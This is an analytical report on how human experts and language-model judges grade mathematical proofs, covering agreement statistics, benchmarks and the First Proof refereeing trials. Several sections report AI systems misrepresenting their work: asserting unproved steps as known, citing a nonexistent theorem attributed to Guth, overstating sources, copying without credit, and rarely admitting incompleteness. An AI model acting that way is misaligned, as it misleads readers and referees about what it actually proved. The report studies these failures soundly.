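The table gives the kappas for each pair of evaluators. The figures in brackets estimate how many of the 55 answers in each condition the pair disagreed on, assuming each evaluator accepted a quarter of the answers, which is close to the average.

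| Pair of evaluators | Direct question | Step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.77 (5 answers) | 0.48 (11 answers) |
| First and third | 0.69 (6 answers) | 0.83 (4 answers) |
| Second and third | 0.57 (9 answers) | 0.52 (10 answers) |

The large fall from 0.77 to 0.48 comes from only about six answers. With 55 answers, the 95% range is roughly 0.57 to 0.97 around the first figure and 0.20 to 0.76 around the second. The real uncertainty is greater because the five models answered the same 11 problems, so a single ambiguous problem could cause several disagreements.

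The sample is large enough to show that the evaluators agreed more than they would by chance. It is too small to rank the pairs, to show that step-by-step answers are harder to grade, or to establish that people agree with one another more than they agree with a model. Agreement within the human pairs averaged 0.68 and 0.61 in the two conditions, while agreement between the evaluators and the model judge, GPT-4o, averaged 0.50 and 0.57. *GTBench* concludes that people cannot reliably delegate the grading of graduate proofs to a model judge. That may have been true of GPT-4o, which was already an old model, but these numbers only weakly support a general rule.

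Even the moderate agreement may overstate the evaluators' reliability. They accepted 81% of GPT-5's answers to the direct questions and none from Llama 3.3, a much weaker model. Graders can agree well on a collection like this by separating excellent answers from hopeless ones. A collection of proofs from only strong models would test whether they can find the few that contain a subtle error.

### Cues that graders use

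Graders cannot check every line with equal care, so they use other information to decide where to look and how much to trust the author. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians assessed six arguments. Their evaluations of identical arguments depended on whether the researchers attributed them to a mathematician or an undergraduate. In *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos argue that some mathematicians sometimes become highly confident in a result because an authority vouches for it, and sometimes remain unsure after reading a proof.

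Graders can reasonably trust an expert's omitted step more than a beginner's, because the expert is more likely to know how to fill it in. They can't judge a language model's omissions this way, because a model may prove a difficult lemma correctly and then make an elementary mistake. The judges of the Open Proof Corpus knew they were reading models' work and had instructions not to give the author the benefit of the doubt. This helps prevent false acceptances but can lead judges to reject a correct proof that is merely brief.

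Graders also use presentation as a cue. One of Weber's mathematicians rejected a student's proof because its first three lines were awkward, although the other seven accepted it. People with less training may rely on form even more. Weber cites a study by Martin and Harel in which trainee primary-school teachers accepted flawed arguments in a traditional two-column layout but rejected valid proofs written in paragraphs.

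A grader who awards no marks for style may still use it to decide how carefully to read. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and Fields Medallist, explains that this used to work because a terrible mathematician would also write badly and emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he says. Models can write like a competent mathematician even when the argument is unsound, and Tao warns that people may accept incorrect proofs because they look rigorous.

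The Open Proof Corpus contains several examples of such misleading signals. The prompt told the models to state any uncertainty, but only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions stated that the model could not solve the problem, and all but five of those came from OpenAI's o3. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same geometry problem from the 2004 IMO Shortlist in more than 15 solutions, often to problems unrelated to geometry. It did so where it appeared to be stuck, so a reader who took the citation as a sign of careful work would have accepted the proof at its weakest point.

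Grok 3 mini's answer was misleading in a different way. The model checked a geometric claim on particular triangles, attributed the numerical discrepancies to rounding, and then appealed to symmetry to extend the claim to every acute-angled triangle. The passage is worded like a proof but supports the general claim only with examples.

Poor presentation can also make a sound argument look worse than it is. In *GTBench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers averaged 3,976 words when it was asked directly and 7,611 when it was told to work step by step, compared with 243 and 310 for GPT-5. The evaluators reported difficulty finding the core argument in Gemini's answers. They accepted 21% of its direct answers and 18% of its step-by-step answers, but with 11 problems that difference is too small to show that length affected their verdicts.

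These examples support Tao's concern, but they don't measure how often polished writing leads an expert to accept a wrong proof. An experiment could put the same error into a fluent and a clumsy version of a proof, assign the versions to graders at random, and compare how many accept each. Until someone does this, the strongest reason for concern is how mathematicians read proofs. Weber's participants accepted without comment more than half of the assertions they read, and a fluent false step may be among the easiest to accept this way.

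## How well language models grade proofs

A language model can grade proofs faster and more cheaply than an expert, and it can grade the same proof any number of times. Accuracy depends on which model is used and what the user supplies along with the proof.

### What a model judge reads and decides

At minimum, the judge receives the problem and the proof. The user can add a reference solution, a marking scheme or both. The judge returns a verdict or a score, usually with a list of the errors it found.

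The instructions can also specify how the judge should read the proof. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes one set that tells the model to start at the beginning, check that each step is correct and follows from the earlier ones, and stop at the first step that fails. On the horse proof, a judge that did this properly would stop at the claim that the two groups overlap. Another set gives the model the role of a coordinator at the International Mathematical Olympiad and lists reasons to fail a proof, such as a missing case, a theorem used without checking its conditions, or a proof of something other than what the problem asked. Both sets require a verdict of correct or incorrect.

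A score out of 7 is harder to give, because the judge must decide how far an incomplete proof got. One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad describes a polynomial whose factors all have zeros among their coefficients, and asks for a proof that at least one of its roots is not a real number. The marking scheme in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* awards:

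- 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case
- 2 points for showing that two of the factors have a zero coefficient in the same position
- 2 points for deducing that a smaller factor has two zero coefficients in a row
- 2 points for proving that such a polynomial cannot have only distinct real roots

A proof that stops after the second step can earn at most 3 points, and one that only works through examples earns none. Without the marking scheme, a judge would have to work out that the last two steps are worth more than half the points.

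A model may also give the same proof different scores on different runs, because it generates text partly at random. Users can run it several times and combine the scores. If five runs give 3, 3, 3, 2 and 7, the median and the most common score are both 3, but the 7 raises the mean to 3.6.

### The value of a marking scheme

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* tested these choices on ProofBench, a collection of 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. It includes 435 solutions, one each from o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for every problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro also drafted the marking schemes from reference solutions, and experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality.

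Five experts with experience of the Putnam or national Olympiads worked on the project, and three of them graded these solutions from 0 to 7. They used the scheme as a guide and gave credit for valid methods that it did not mention. For the 41% of solutions that two experts graded, the two scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

The researchers then had six models grade the same solutions with different materials. The table gives the mean absolute error in points, with margins of roughly 0.1 to 0.3.

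| Model judge | Problem and proof only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme reduced every judge's error more than the reference solution did. Adding the reference solution to the scheme helped only o3. The average expert score was 2.38, so a judge that gave every proof zero would have had an error of about 2.4 points. GPT-4o had a larger error than that when given only the problem and the proof.

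Without these materials, judges were mostly too generous. o3 overrated proofs by 0.9 points on average, and it overrated the worst proofs the most. It scored proofs in the 0–2 range 1.7 points higher without the materials than with them, and proofs in the 5–7 range 0.8 points lower. Apparently, o3 could detect that a proof had some merit but not measure how close the proof came to a solution.

ProofGrader, the researchers' best configuration, gives o3 the reference solution and the marking scheme, lets it credit alternative methods, and takes the median of five runs. Its mean absolute error was 0.926, compared with 0.98 for an average single run, so most of its accuracy comes from the model and the materials rather than from taking the median. Its scores were within one point of the experts' for 78% of the solutions, which is lower than the 87.5% agreement between two experts, but the comparison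 is inexact because only some of the solutions had two expert grades. The researchers also chose the configuration on the same solutions that they used to report its error, so its error on new solutions is probably higher.

They inspected 50 solutions on which at least two of the five runs missed the expert score by two points or more. ProofGrader sometimes rewarded a proof for following the structure of the marking scheme, or for using sophisticated methods, even though the proof's central claim was false. It also treated fatal errors as minor omissions. In other cases it was too harsh, deducting points twice for one flaw or requiring justification for very small steps.

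A low error can also mean that the proofs were easy to grade. On solutions from two much weaker models, ProofGrader's error fell to 0.43. About 70% of those solutions deserved no points, and giving every solution zero would have produced an error of about 0.85. o3 without the extra materials had an error of 1.76 on the same solutions, so it must have given many points to solutions that deserved none.

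### Choosing the best of sixteen proofs

People can also use a judge to choose among several attempts at a problem. To test this, the ProofBench researchers had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and three experts scored all 464. Each judge used o3 as its model and picked one proof per problem.

The proofs that ProofGrader picked had an average expert score of 4.14. Those picked by a binary judge, which only labels proofs correct or incorrect, averaged 2.48. Always picking the proof with the highest expert score would have given an average of 4.62, so ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the binary judge and the best possible result.

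One reason is that a binary judge cannot rank proofs that it gives the same label. If it calls four proofs correct and the experts gave them 7, 6, 5 and 2, a random choice among them averages 5. If it calls all 16 incorrect, it has no basis for choosing. That probably happened often. Even the ideal judge averaged only 4.62, so many problems had no fully correct proof among the 16. Some of ProofGrader's advantage must therefore come from picking a proof worth 3 points over one worth 0, which is useful for training a model but not for a mathematician who needs a correct proof.

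The researchers illustrate the difference with a solution to Problem 4 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem starts with a whole number and repeatedly replaces it with the sum of its three largest proper divisors, meaning divisors smaller than the number itself. The task is to find which starting numbers allow this to continue forever. Starting from 72 gives 36 + 24 + 18 = 78, and 78 gives 39 + 26 + 13 = 78, so the sequence stays at 78. Starting from 30 gives 15 + 10 + 6 = 31, which is prime and has only one proper divisor, so the sequence stops.

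A full solution can proceed in three stages:

1. Show that the proposed starting numbers work.
2. Prove that every number in an endless sequence is a multiple of 6.
3. Work out what the rule does to multiples of 6. A multiple of 6 that is not divisible by 4 or 5 stays the same, because a half, a third and a sixth of it add up to the whole. If it is divisible by 4, the rule multiplies it by 13/12. Each such step uses up two factors of 2 and one factor of 3, so this cannot go on forever. If it is divisible by 5 but not by 4, the next number is odd, which stage 2 rules out.

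*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* reports that experts gave one model's solution 6 out of 7. A language model judge that scored out of 7 also gave it 6, because the solution completed all the stages of the proof and contained only a minor arithmetic slip. A judge that could only accept or reject the proof rejected it after finding an incorrect inequality and a false auxiliary claim.

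The binary judge was right if "correct" means that every statement in the proof is true, but wrong under the rule of the Open Proof Corpus, which counts any proof worth at least 5 points as correct. The example shows how much a single verdict can leave out, but it does not show that the binary judge misread the proof.

### Why one reading is often not enough for partial credit

*RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) found that models could reliably identify incorrect Olympiad solutions, even when the errors were subtle, but were poor at deciding how many points to give them. An error matters more when later steps depend on it, and a judge who reads the proof only once has to find the error, trace its consequences and convert them into points all at once.

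One remedy is to grade in steps. The system analyses reference solutions, derives a marking scheme for the problem, and grades the proof against it. Its grades agreed more closely with human grades, and it awarded partial credit more consistently.

Results on ProofBench give less support for dividing the work. When the judge listed errors before assigning a score in a second step, o4-mini's error fell from 1.37 to 1.25 points, but o3's rose from 0.96 to 1.07. The judges here already had a marking scheme, so the gain that Mahdavi and colleagues found may come more from creating the scheme than from the number of steps.

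Ospanov and colleagues used the planted-error solutions described earlier to test how well 14 models award partial credit, measuring their agreement with the expert grades by weighted kappa. Even with a reference solution, a marking scheme and a majority vote over 16 runs, every model scored below 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring in education. The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. The vote improved kappa by only about 5% over a single run, partly because the researchers had set the models to vary little between runs.

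Their own method, MABGrader, has the model argue for each possible grade from 0 to 7. The same model then acts as a judge and rates how fair a grade and its justification seem, on a scale that the researchers convert to 0–1. After trying every grade once, the method chooses the next grade to examine by the highest value of

average rating + c × √(2 ln t / N)

Here t is the number of the round, N is how many times the judge has rated that grade, and c controls how much the method explores. The researchers set c to 0.25. In round 12, a grade with one rating gets a bonus of 0.56, while a grade with four ratings gets 0.28. The judge therefore rates promising grades most often, but returns to a grade with few ratings unless its first rating was clearly low.

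MABGrader raised the kappa of Gemini 3 Pro from 0.46 to 0.63 and that of Qwen3.5-27B from 0.41 to 0.57, compared with a majority vote using ProofGrader's instructions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed at 0.66. Kimi K2.5 improved only from 0.27 to 0.35, although its average overrating fell from 2.2 points to 0.2. The test had only 48 solutions to six problems, so small differences between methods mean little. MABGrader also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it cannot grade a proof of a new result.

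### University proofs and lenient judges

Gonzalez and colleagues tested seven model judges on harder mathematics. Their benchmark, QEDBench, has 272 problems from ten fields, all at the late undergraduate or early graduate level. Five models attempted each problem, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs on a scale of 0 to 1. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

The table compares the verdicts of three of the judges with those of the experts. The last column and the rates at which GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick rejected sound proofs are calculated from the published pass rates and false acceptance rates.

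| Model judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed | Passed proofs that were sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 73% |

Gonzalez and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 as the judge closest to the human pass rate. Its rate was close partly because its mistakes offset each other, as it passed two-fifths of the flawed proofs and failed an eighth of the sound ones. Two judges can therefore have similar pass rates without passing the same proofs.

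Even GPT-5.2 Pro, the best of the seven models, passed 38% of the flawed proofs. If only 1% of proofs were sound and its error rates stayed the same, experts would have to read about 42 passed proofs to find a sound one.

Some of the flawed proofs were near misses. The score just below the pass mark of 0.9 is 0.75, so a judge could pass one of these proofs by scoring it one step too high. To check whether the scale caused the leniency, the researchers asked for a plain pass or fail instead, and the judges were lenient in the same way.

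### Differences between fields

The most inflated scores in Gonzalez and colleagues' study were in combinatorics, where proofs often require constructing an object or counting possibilities. Llama 4 Maverick's scores there were 0.36 too high on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 too high. Claude Opus 4.5 inflated scores by at most 0.18 in any field, and DeepSeek-V3 by at most 0.20. In complex analysis, Grok 4 scored proofs 0.15 too low and DeepSeek-V3 0.14 too low. The researchers suggest that these two models penalised proofs for omitting routine steps, which the experts accepted.

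These differences may arise partly because the models that wrote the proofs also did worst in combinatorics, which gave the judges more flawed proofs to overrate. They do not necessarily mean that the judges understand the field less well. A judge that passes every sound proof and 40% of flawed ones in every field would overstate the pass rate by 4 percentage points where 10% of proofs are flawed, and by 24 points where 60% are. A fairer comparison would use only flawed proofs. The combinatorics pass rates are also all multiples of 1/11, so the field may have had as few as 11 problems.

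Changing the grading criteria made little difference. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' scores under the specialist standard and 0.67 under the stricter standard for undergraduate courses. The scores fell slightly under the stricter standard, with the average for Gemini 3 Pro's proofs going from 0.957 to 0.926. The researchers conclude that the model's default standard of rigour affects its grading more than its instructions do. But the experts graded only by the specialist standard, so it is unknown how much the scores should have changed.

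### Style and family resemblance

A language model may favour proofs that look professional. Gonzalez and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to give higher grades to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting. The correlations were about 0.17 and 0.16, so typesetting accounted for only about 3% of the variation in grades. The researchers found no such relationship for GPT-5.2 Pro.

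The study's comparison of written comments more directly addresses the concern that polished writing can hide a particular error, which typesetting density does not measure. Experts penalised missing assumptions and broken chains of reasoning, while model judges often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure. In one graph theory proof, the model that wrote it assumed the result it needed and ignored the requirement that the graph be connected.

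Judges may also favour proofs from their own model family. On ProofBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own proofs by 1.42 points and underrated o3's by 0.09. However, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 also overrated Gemini's proofs, by 0.31 and 0.96 points respectively, so those proofs were apparently easy to overrate, and self-preference may explain only part of the gap.

All three judges graded proofs from all three authors, so a simple average can separate these effects. On average, the judges overrated their own proofs by 0.68 points and the others' proofs by 0.30. The difference, about 0.4 points out of 7, is a better estimate of self-preference than Gemini's 1.42, although three judges are too few to establish a general rule. Gonzalez and colleagues found a smaller effect. After they adjusted for the quality of each proof and the strictness of each judge, having a judge and author from the same family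 changed the score by between −0.014 and +0.033 on a scale of 0 to 1, or at most about 0.2 points out of 7.

### When a cheaper judge is good enough

The ProofBench researchers conclude that the choice of model matters much more than the materials it receives. Their figures support this only because they include GPT-4o, which did far worse than the rest. With both a reference solution and a marking scheme, the other five judges had errors of 0.96 to 1.37, a spread of 0.4 points, whereas supplying those materials reduced each judge's error by 0.5 to 1.5 points.

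A cheaper model with a marking scheme can grade more accurately than a stronger one without it. o4-mini's error was 1.23 points with the scheme, while o3's was 1.68 when it saw only the problem and the proof. Where a solution already exists, as in coursework and competitions, it may be worth writing a good marking scheme before paying for a stronger model.

The judge must be a fairly strong model. Ospanov and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B graded worse when they had the extra materials. They often failed to follow the reference solution and invented claims about it. In another experiment in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, the open models Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 70B were much weaker judges than the leading closed models.

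The number of runs also affects the cost. To choose among 16 proofs, ProofGrader runs o3 five times on each, or 80 times in all. A full tournament, in which a model compares every pair of proofs, needs 120 comparisons, and a knockout contest needs 15. Both chose worse proofs than ProofGrader did. The researchers describe such contests as much more expensive than ProofGrader, but by this count a single knockout is not.

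Another way to save money would be to have a cheap judge screen proofs for a better, more expensive one. A lenient screen would save little. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, passed 90% of the QEDBench proofs, all of which the second judge would still have to read. A strict screen would save more, but any sound proof it rejected would never reach the better judge.

These comparisons can become outdated quickly. ProofBench used judges from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have since overtaken Gemini 3 Pro and the other judges in these studies. The newer models may well make fewer grading errors, but it would still be necessary to measure how often they pass flawed proofs, because the proofs are also getting better and the errors in them harder to find.

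Developers of model judges have been cautious about relying on them. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced ProofAutoGrader, which grades proofs by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and grading guidelines. The paper calls the tool a reasonable proxy for expert grading but bases all its main results on grading by human experts.

### Do judges recognise validity or imitate graders?

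Nearly all these studies score a judge by its agreement with human graders. A judge could score well by imitating how graders award points, even if it often misjudged whether an argument was valid.

ProofBench provides some evidence for this objection. When the researchers replaced the marking scheme with a new one generated by the same model from the same instructions, o3's grading error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 points. With a scheme written by o3, the error was 1.20. The proofs were the same, so part of the original agreement came from sharing the graders' scheme. This may have affected partial credit more than decisions about validity, because two reasonable schemes can divide seven points differently and still lead to the same decisions about which proofs are complete.

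The human grades were not fully independent either. Graders could consult an AI-generated judgement, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had drafted their marking schemes. In QEDBench, GPT-5.2 Pro drafted the criteria and was also the judge closest to the experts. The experts had revised its drafts repeatedly, but the final criteria may still have reflected what the drafts emphasized.

An experiment by Ospanov and colleagues shows that training can correct a model's average grade without teaching it to tell which proofs deserve more points. They trained two small models on proofs with planted errors and known grades, some with a reference solution and marking scheme and some without. Without these materials, Qwen3.5-27B scored proofs on average 3.4 points too low before training and 0.2 points too high afterwards, but its weighted kappa after training was just 0.06, barely better than chance. With the materials,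 its kappa rose from 0.36 to 0.47. Both models answered without a separate reasoning stage, so stronger judges may learn more from such training.

In the test with 16 proofs per problem, two experts who had not graded ProofBench did most of the grading, and ProofGrader still chose nearly as well as the ideal judge. This counts against the simple objection that it relied only on the original graders' quirks. But both sets of graders used the same procedure, so ProofGrader may still have relied on habits the procedure encouraged.

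Planted errors offer a more independent check, because the researchers know where the errors are. Tests with them also show that the models rely on having a solution to compare with the proof. When Ospanov and colleagues withheld the reference solution and marking scheme, the highest weighted kappa of any model fell to 0.53.

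## Blind refereeing of proofs for unpublished research problems

New research has no marking scheme, and few people can check it. First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that somebody has solved but whose solutions are not yet published, so the models cannot have seen those solutions. The organisers ran three batches of ten problems in 2026 and changed the judging each time.

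### A first batch without referees

In early February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted *First Proof* (2026), a set of ten questions from their own research, most of them lemmas from larger works. They kept the proofs, each about five pages or less, encrypted for about a week. Anyone could try the problems with any system. There was no formal grading scheme, because a question can have several correct proofs or counterexamples, which only a human expert could assess.

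The organisers also ran their own tests. Kolda, who contributed one of the ten problems, says in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro solved two of them. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* adds that the systems confidently produced proofs for all ten.

Mathematicians used a message board to discuss the public's and the companies' attempts. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that some of these proofs were nearly impossible to check. It was also hard to tell how much of the work people had done. The introduction to Kolda's essay quotes OpenAI acknowledging that its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful.

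OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that, based on feedback from experts, six of them had a high chance of being correct (problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). In OpenAI's *first proof submissions* (2026), the company withdrew its claim for problem 2, because the official commentary and further analysis by the community over the next few days had convinced it that the proof was wrong. It stood by the other five. The Sociable reports the two claims in the opposite order, as if the count had risen from five to six.

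One of the proofs from Aletheia, Google's system for mathematics, was also wrong. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examined two of Aletheia's answers to problem 7 and judged one valid and the other invalid. The invalid answer contained two proofs. The first had a well-hidden fatal error, and the second relied on the first.

Both answers also assumed linearity, a property that specialists take for granted in this problem but that does not hold in general. A reader from outside the field could reject the valid proof for that assumption and miss the real error in the other answer. The researchers stated the assumption explicitly in the invalid answer to test whether their checking program could find the real error.

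Other researchers later organised the kind of grading that the first batch had lacked. For *RMA* (2026), which introduces a system for research mathematics, at least three experts judged each problem's solutions independently, without knowing which system had written them. A first-batch solution counted as correct only if every expert accepted it and as incorrect only if every expert rejected it. All other solutions were classed as inconclusive, so the results show disagreement that a majority vote would hide.

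### Thirty referees and four verdicts

For the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues ran the systems themselves and recruited referees. Mathematicians from a range of fields contributed problems with proofs of at most eight pages, and an expert checked each human solution. The contributors also tried the problems on several leading models for up to 30 minutes each, and none of these models solved any of the ten. The batch therefore provides little evidence of how well models do on typical research lemmas, some of which are easier.

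Four systems took part. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received a single prompt for each problem. The other three were harnesses, programs that call existing models many times and have them check one another's work: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, the UCLA Moonshot Harness, and Momus from Princeton. Each system had 24 hours to answer all ten problems without human help. ProofCouncil produced nothing for Problem 6 because of repeated errors in OpenAI's service, which left 39 submissions.

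The refereeing went as follows:

1. The contributors suggested experts in their fields, and the organisers recruited three for each problem, 30 in all.
2. The organisers replaced the systems' names with random animal names and gave each submission to two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked.
3. The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. They could ask each other mathematical questions for clarification but had instructions to reach their own judgements.
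4. Each referee recommended one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or rejection. Major revisions meant that the strategy could work but needed significant repair, and rejection meant that it was not clearly salvageable.
5. The editors read the reports and settled on one verdict for each submission.

A submission passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. As described earlier, a revision is minor only if nobody would need to review the repair. The table counts the editors' verdicts.

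| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

Seventeen of the 39 submissions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing proof. Momus's design may be capable of better results, since its developers reported that timeouts corrupted the run.

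### How often the referees agreed

According to the editors' summaries, all the referees agreed on whether the submission should pass in 26 of the 39 cases. For the other 13, the summaries mention no split but do not give every referee's recommendation.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* uses a test set of undisputed cases that has 13 flawed proofs and leaves out one system, almost certainly Momus. The editors failed exactly 13 submissions from the other three systems, so the referees must have agreed on all 13, including three where their agreement was unclear from the summaries. That raises the number of cases known to be unanimous to 29 of 39, and the true share could be anywhere from 74% to 100%.

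Chance alone would produce much less agreement. If referees passed 44% of submissions at random, two of them would agree about half the time and three about a quarter of the time. But many of the failed proofs were easy to fail. Some reached the wrong answer and others included a statement that they were incomplete, so the observed agreement doesn't show how well referees agree on subtle errors.

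Agreement was weaker on the finer grades. Only three of the 16 passing submissions from those three systems were rated essentially flawless by every referee, and each of the other 13 had at least one referee who wanted some revision. On ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 1, for example, one referee asked for minor revisions because some of the wording was hard to understand, while the other called the solution essentially flawless.

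### Three proofs that failed

ChatGPT's answer to Problem 5 contained the subtlest error described here. The problem concerns a quantity that spreads like heat, receives random noise everywhere and gets an extra push wherever its value is zero. The task was to decide whether the system can have more than one equilibrium, meaning a probability distribution that does not change over time.

ChatGPT correctly proved that an equilibrium exists. To rule out a second one, it needed a certain property to hold from every starting point, but the published result it cited guarantees the property only "almost everywhere". This means the property can fail at some starting points, as long as their total probability under the equilibrium is zero.

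A simpler system shows why the exceptions matter. Suppose a particle moves at random in one of two sealed rooms, with one equilibrium in each room. The left room's equilibrium gives the whole right room a probability of zero. A property that holds almost everywhere by that measure can therefore fail at every point in the right room, where the second equilibrium lies.

ChatGPT had called the stronger property the "key point" in its write-up. All three referees recommended rejecting the proof, and the editors noted that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error. ChatGPT's answer, that there is at most one equilibrium, was still correct. ProofCouncil proved it by a different and novel route, and all three referees rated that proof essentially flawless. A judge who compared only the final answers would have accepted both submissions.

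Problem 4 was to prove a limit on certain maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially equivalent to the result it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem, but the paper contains no such statement. ChatGPT then derived the required result from the invented theorem in a few trivial steps.

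All three referees noticed the error in the quotation from Guth's paper. Everything after the quotation follows from it, so a judge who trusted the citation would find nothing wrong. To catch the error, a reader has to know the paper or look it up, and specialists in Guth's field are more likely than most to do either.

The referees found the same fault in ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8 but disagreed about the verdict. The problem concerns matroids, structures that generalise independent vectors, and asks whether a symmetry that reverses one ordering extends to a larger ordering. ProofCouncil relied on a claim about one of its equations and presented it as a known fact, but one of the two sources it cited proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant.

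The referees thought the claim was probably true but could not find it in the literature. They spent a lot of time on it and had some ideas for a proof, but agreed that completing one would take substantial work. They debated whether this called for major revisions or rejection, and the editors chose rejection.

The rule for minor revisions could not settle the disagreement over Problem 8, because nobody thought the repair was minor. The referees had to guess whether an unproved statement could be proved and, if it could, how much of the strategy would still work. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 10 received major revisions, but its approach was clearly sound, and one referee estimated that an expert could fix the write-up in two days to a week. The two verdicts on Problem 8 both count as a fail, so a pass-or-fail tally records its referees as agreeing.

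### Detailed routine steps and missing hard ones

Each of these proofs failed at its most difficult point. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the systems repeatedly worked through routine parts in great detail and passed over the hardest steps, sometimes with a phrase such as "standard arguments". In Moskowitz's article, Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organisers, describes an unusual "texture", with many citations for routine steps and less detail where the argument is hardest.

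ChatGPT's answer to Problem 8, for example, was clearly written and covered easy material at length, but it gave the crucial step only one vague paragraph, with citations to important but irrelevant works. Needless detail does not by itself indicate a flaw, since the UCLA harness's proof for Problem 9 passed even though it explained that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1.

On Problem 3, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT each reduced the main question to two lemmas, citing published sources that do not appear to contain them. The referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA harness's lemmas. They also noted that even a slightly weaker form of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would settle a version of an open conjecture. The remaining steps of ChatGPT's argument appeared to be correct.

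Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team offers a partial explanation in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). He says that on some of the unsolved problems, the systems seemed to be "missing one more critical and unexpected idea". A system without that idea can still write the rest of the proof, but it must then either acknowledge the gap or assert the missing step without proving it.

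A model's instructions may influence whether it admits that its proof is incomplete. ChatGPT's prompt included an instruction not to return until it had a complete proof. The editors mention an admission of incompleteness in five of the failed submissions, all from harnesses and none from ChatGPT. The prompt is only one possible cause of this difference, since the cases are few and the systems are very different.

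Checking a few steps at random is a poor way to find such gaps, because most steps are routine and sound. An expert who knows where the difficulty lies can go straight to it, which is a strong reason to use specialists as referees. Checking still took them considerable effort. Lauren Williams, another of the organisers, called the grading "a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

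### Missing and false citations

The referees flagged missing or incorrect references in at least 23 of the 39 submissions. These included at least 11 of the 17 that passed, two of which the editors had rated essentially flawless.

A missing citation mainly deprives the earlier author of credit. Richard Schwartz contributed Problem 2, a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that he had answered in an earlier paper. ProofCouncil adapted parts of that paper line by line, including its labels, without citing it. The UCLA harness also followed Schwartz's argument and cited two older authors but not him. Both proofs passed with minor revisions because the referees had instructions not to fail a correct proof for its citations. The editors thought a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's version immediately.

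Uncredited borrowing can be hard to detect. In the first batch, two systems solved Kolda's problem with a published technique that was not in her solution, and neither cited a source. She suspected a common source only because the two answers were so similar, and had to track it down herself. Missing references also make a proof harder for a referee to check. For example, ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 9 described some results as "standard" although they came from recent papers.

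A false citation can hide a gap in a proof. In at least seven of the 22 failed submissions, a needed step or definition rested on a source that did not support it. The referees had to check that the source existed, that it contained the stated result, and that the result applied to the problem. Automatically checking that references exist would not have caught the error in ChatGPT's answer to Problem 5, which cited a real result but overstated its strength.

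### What the second batch leaves unknown

The referees' error rates are unknown because the organisers planted no errors and did not mix in human proofs of known quality, and no later check has scored the verdicts. The 17 passing proofs may include some with flaws that every referee missed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* treats the referees' findings as correct when it tests model judges, so any mistake the referees shared would affect the judges' scores.

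The referees sometimes worked on a gap in a proof together, as they did in discussing Problem 8. This probably improved the verdicts, since one referee could explain a point that another had misunderstood. It also makes their agreement weaker evidence that a verdict is correct, because one referee's mistaken explanation could persuade the others.

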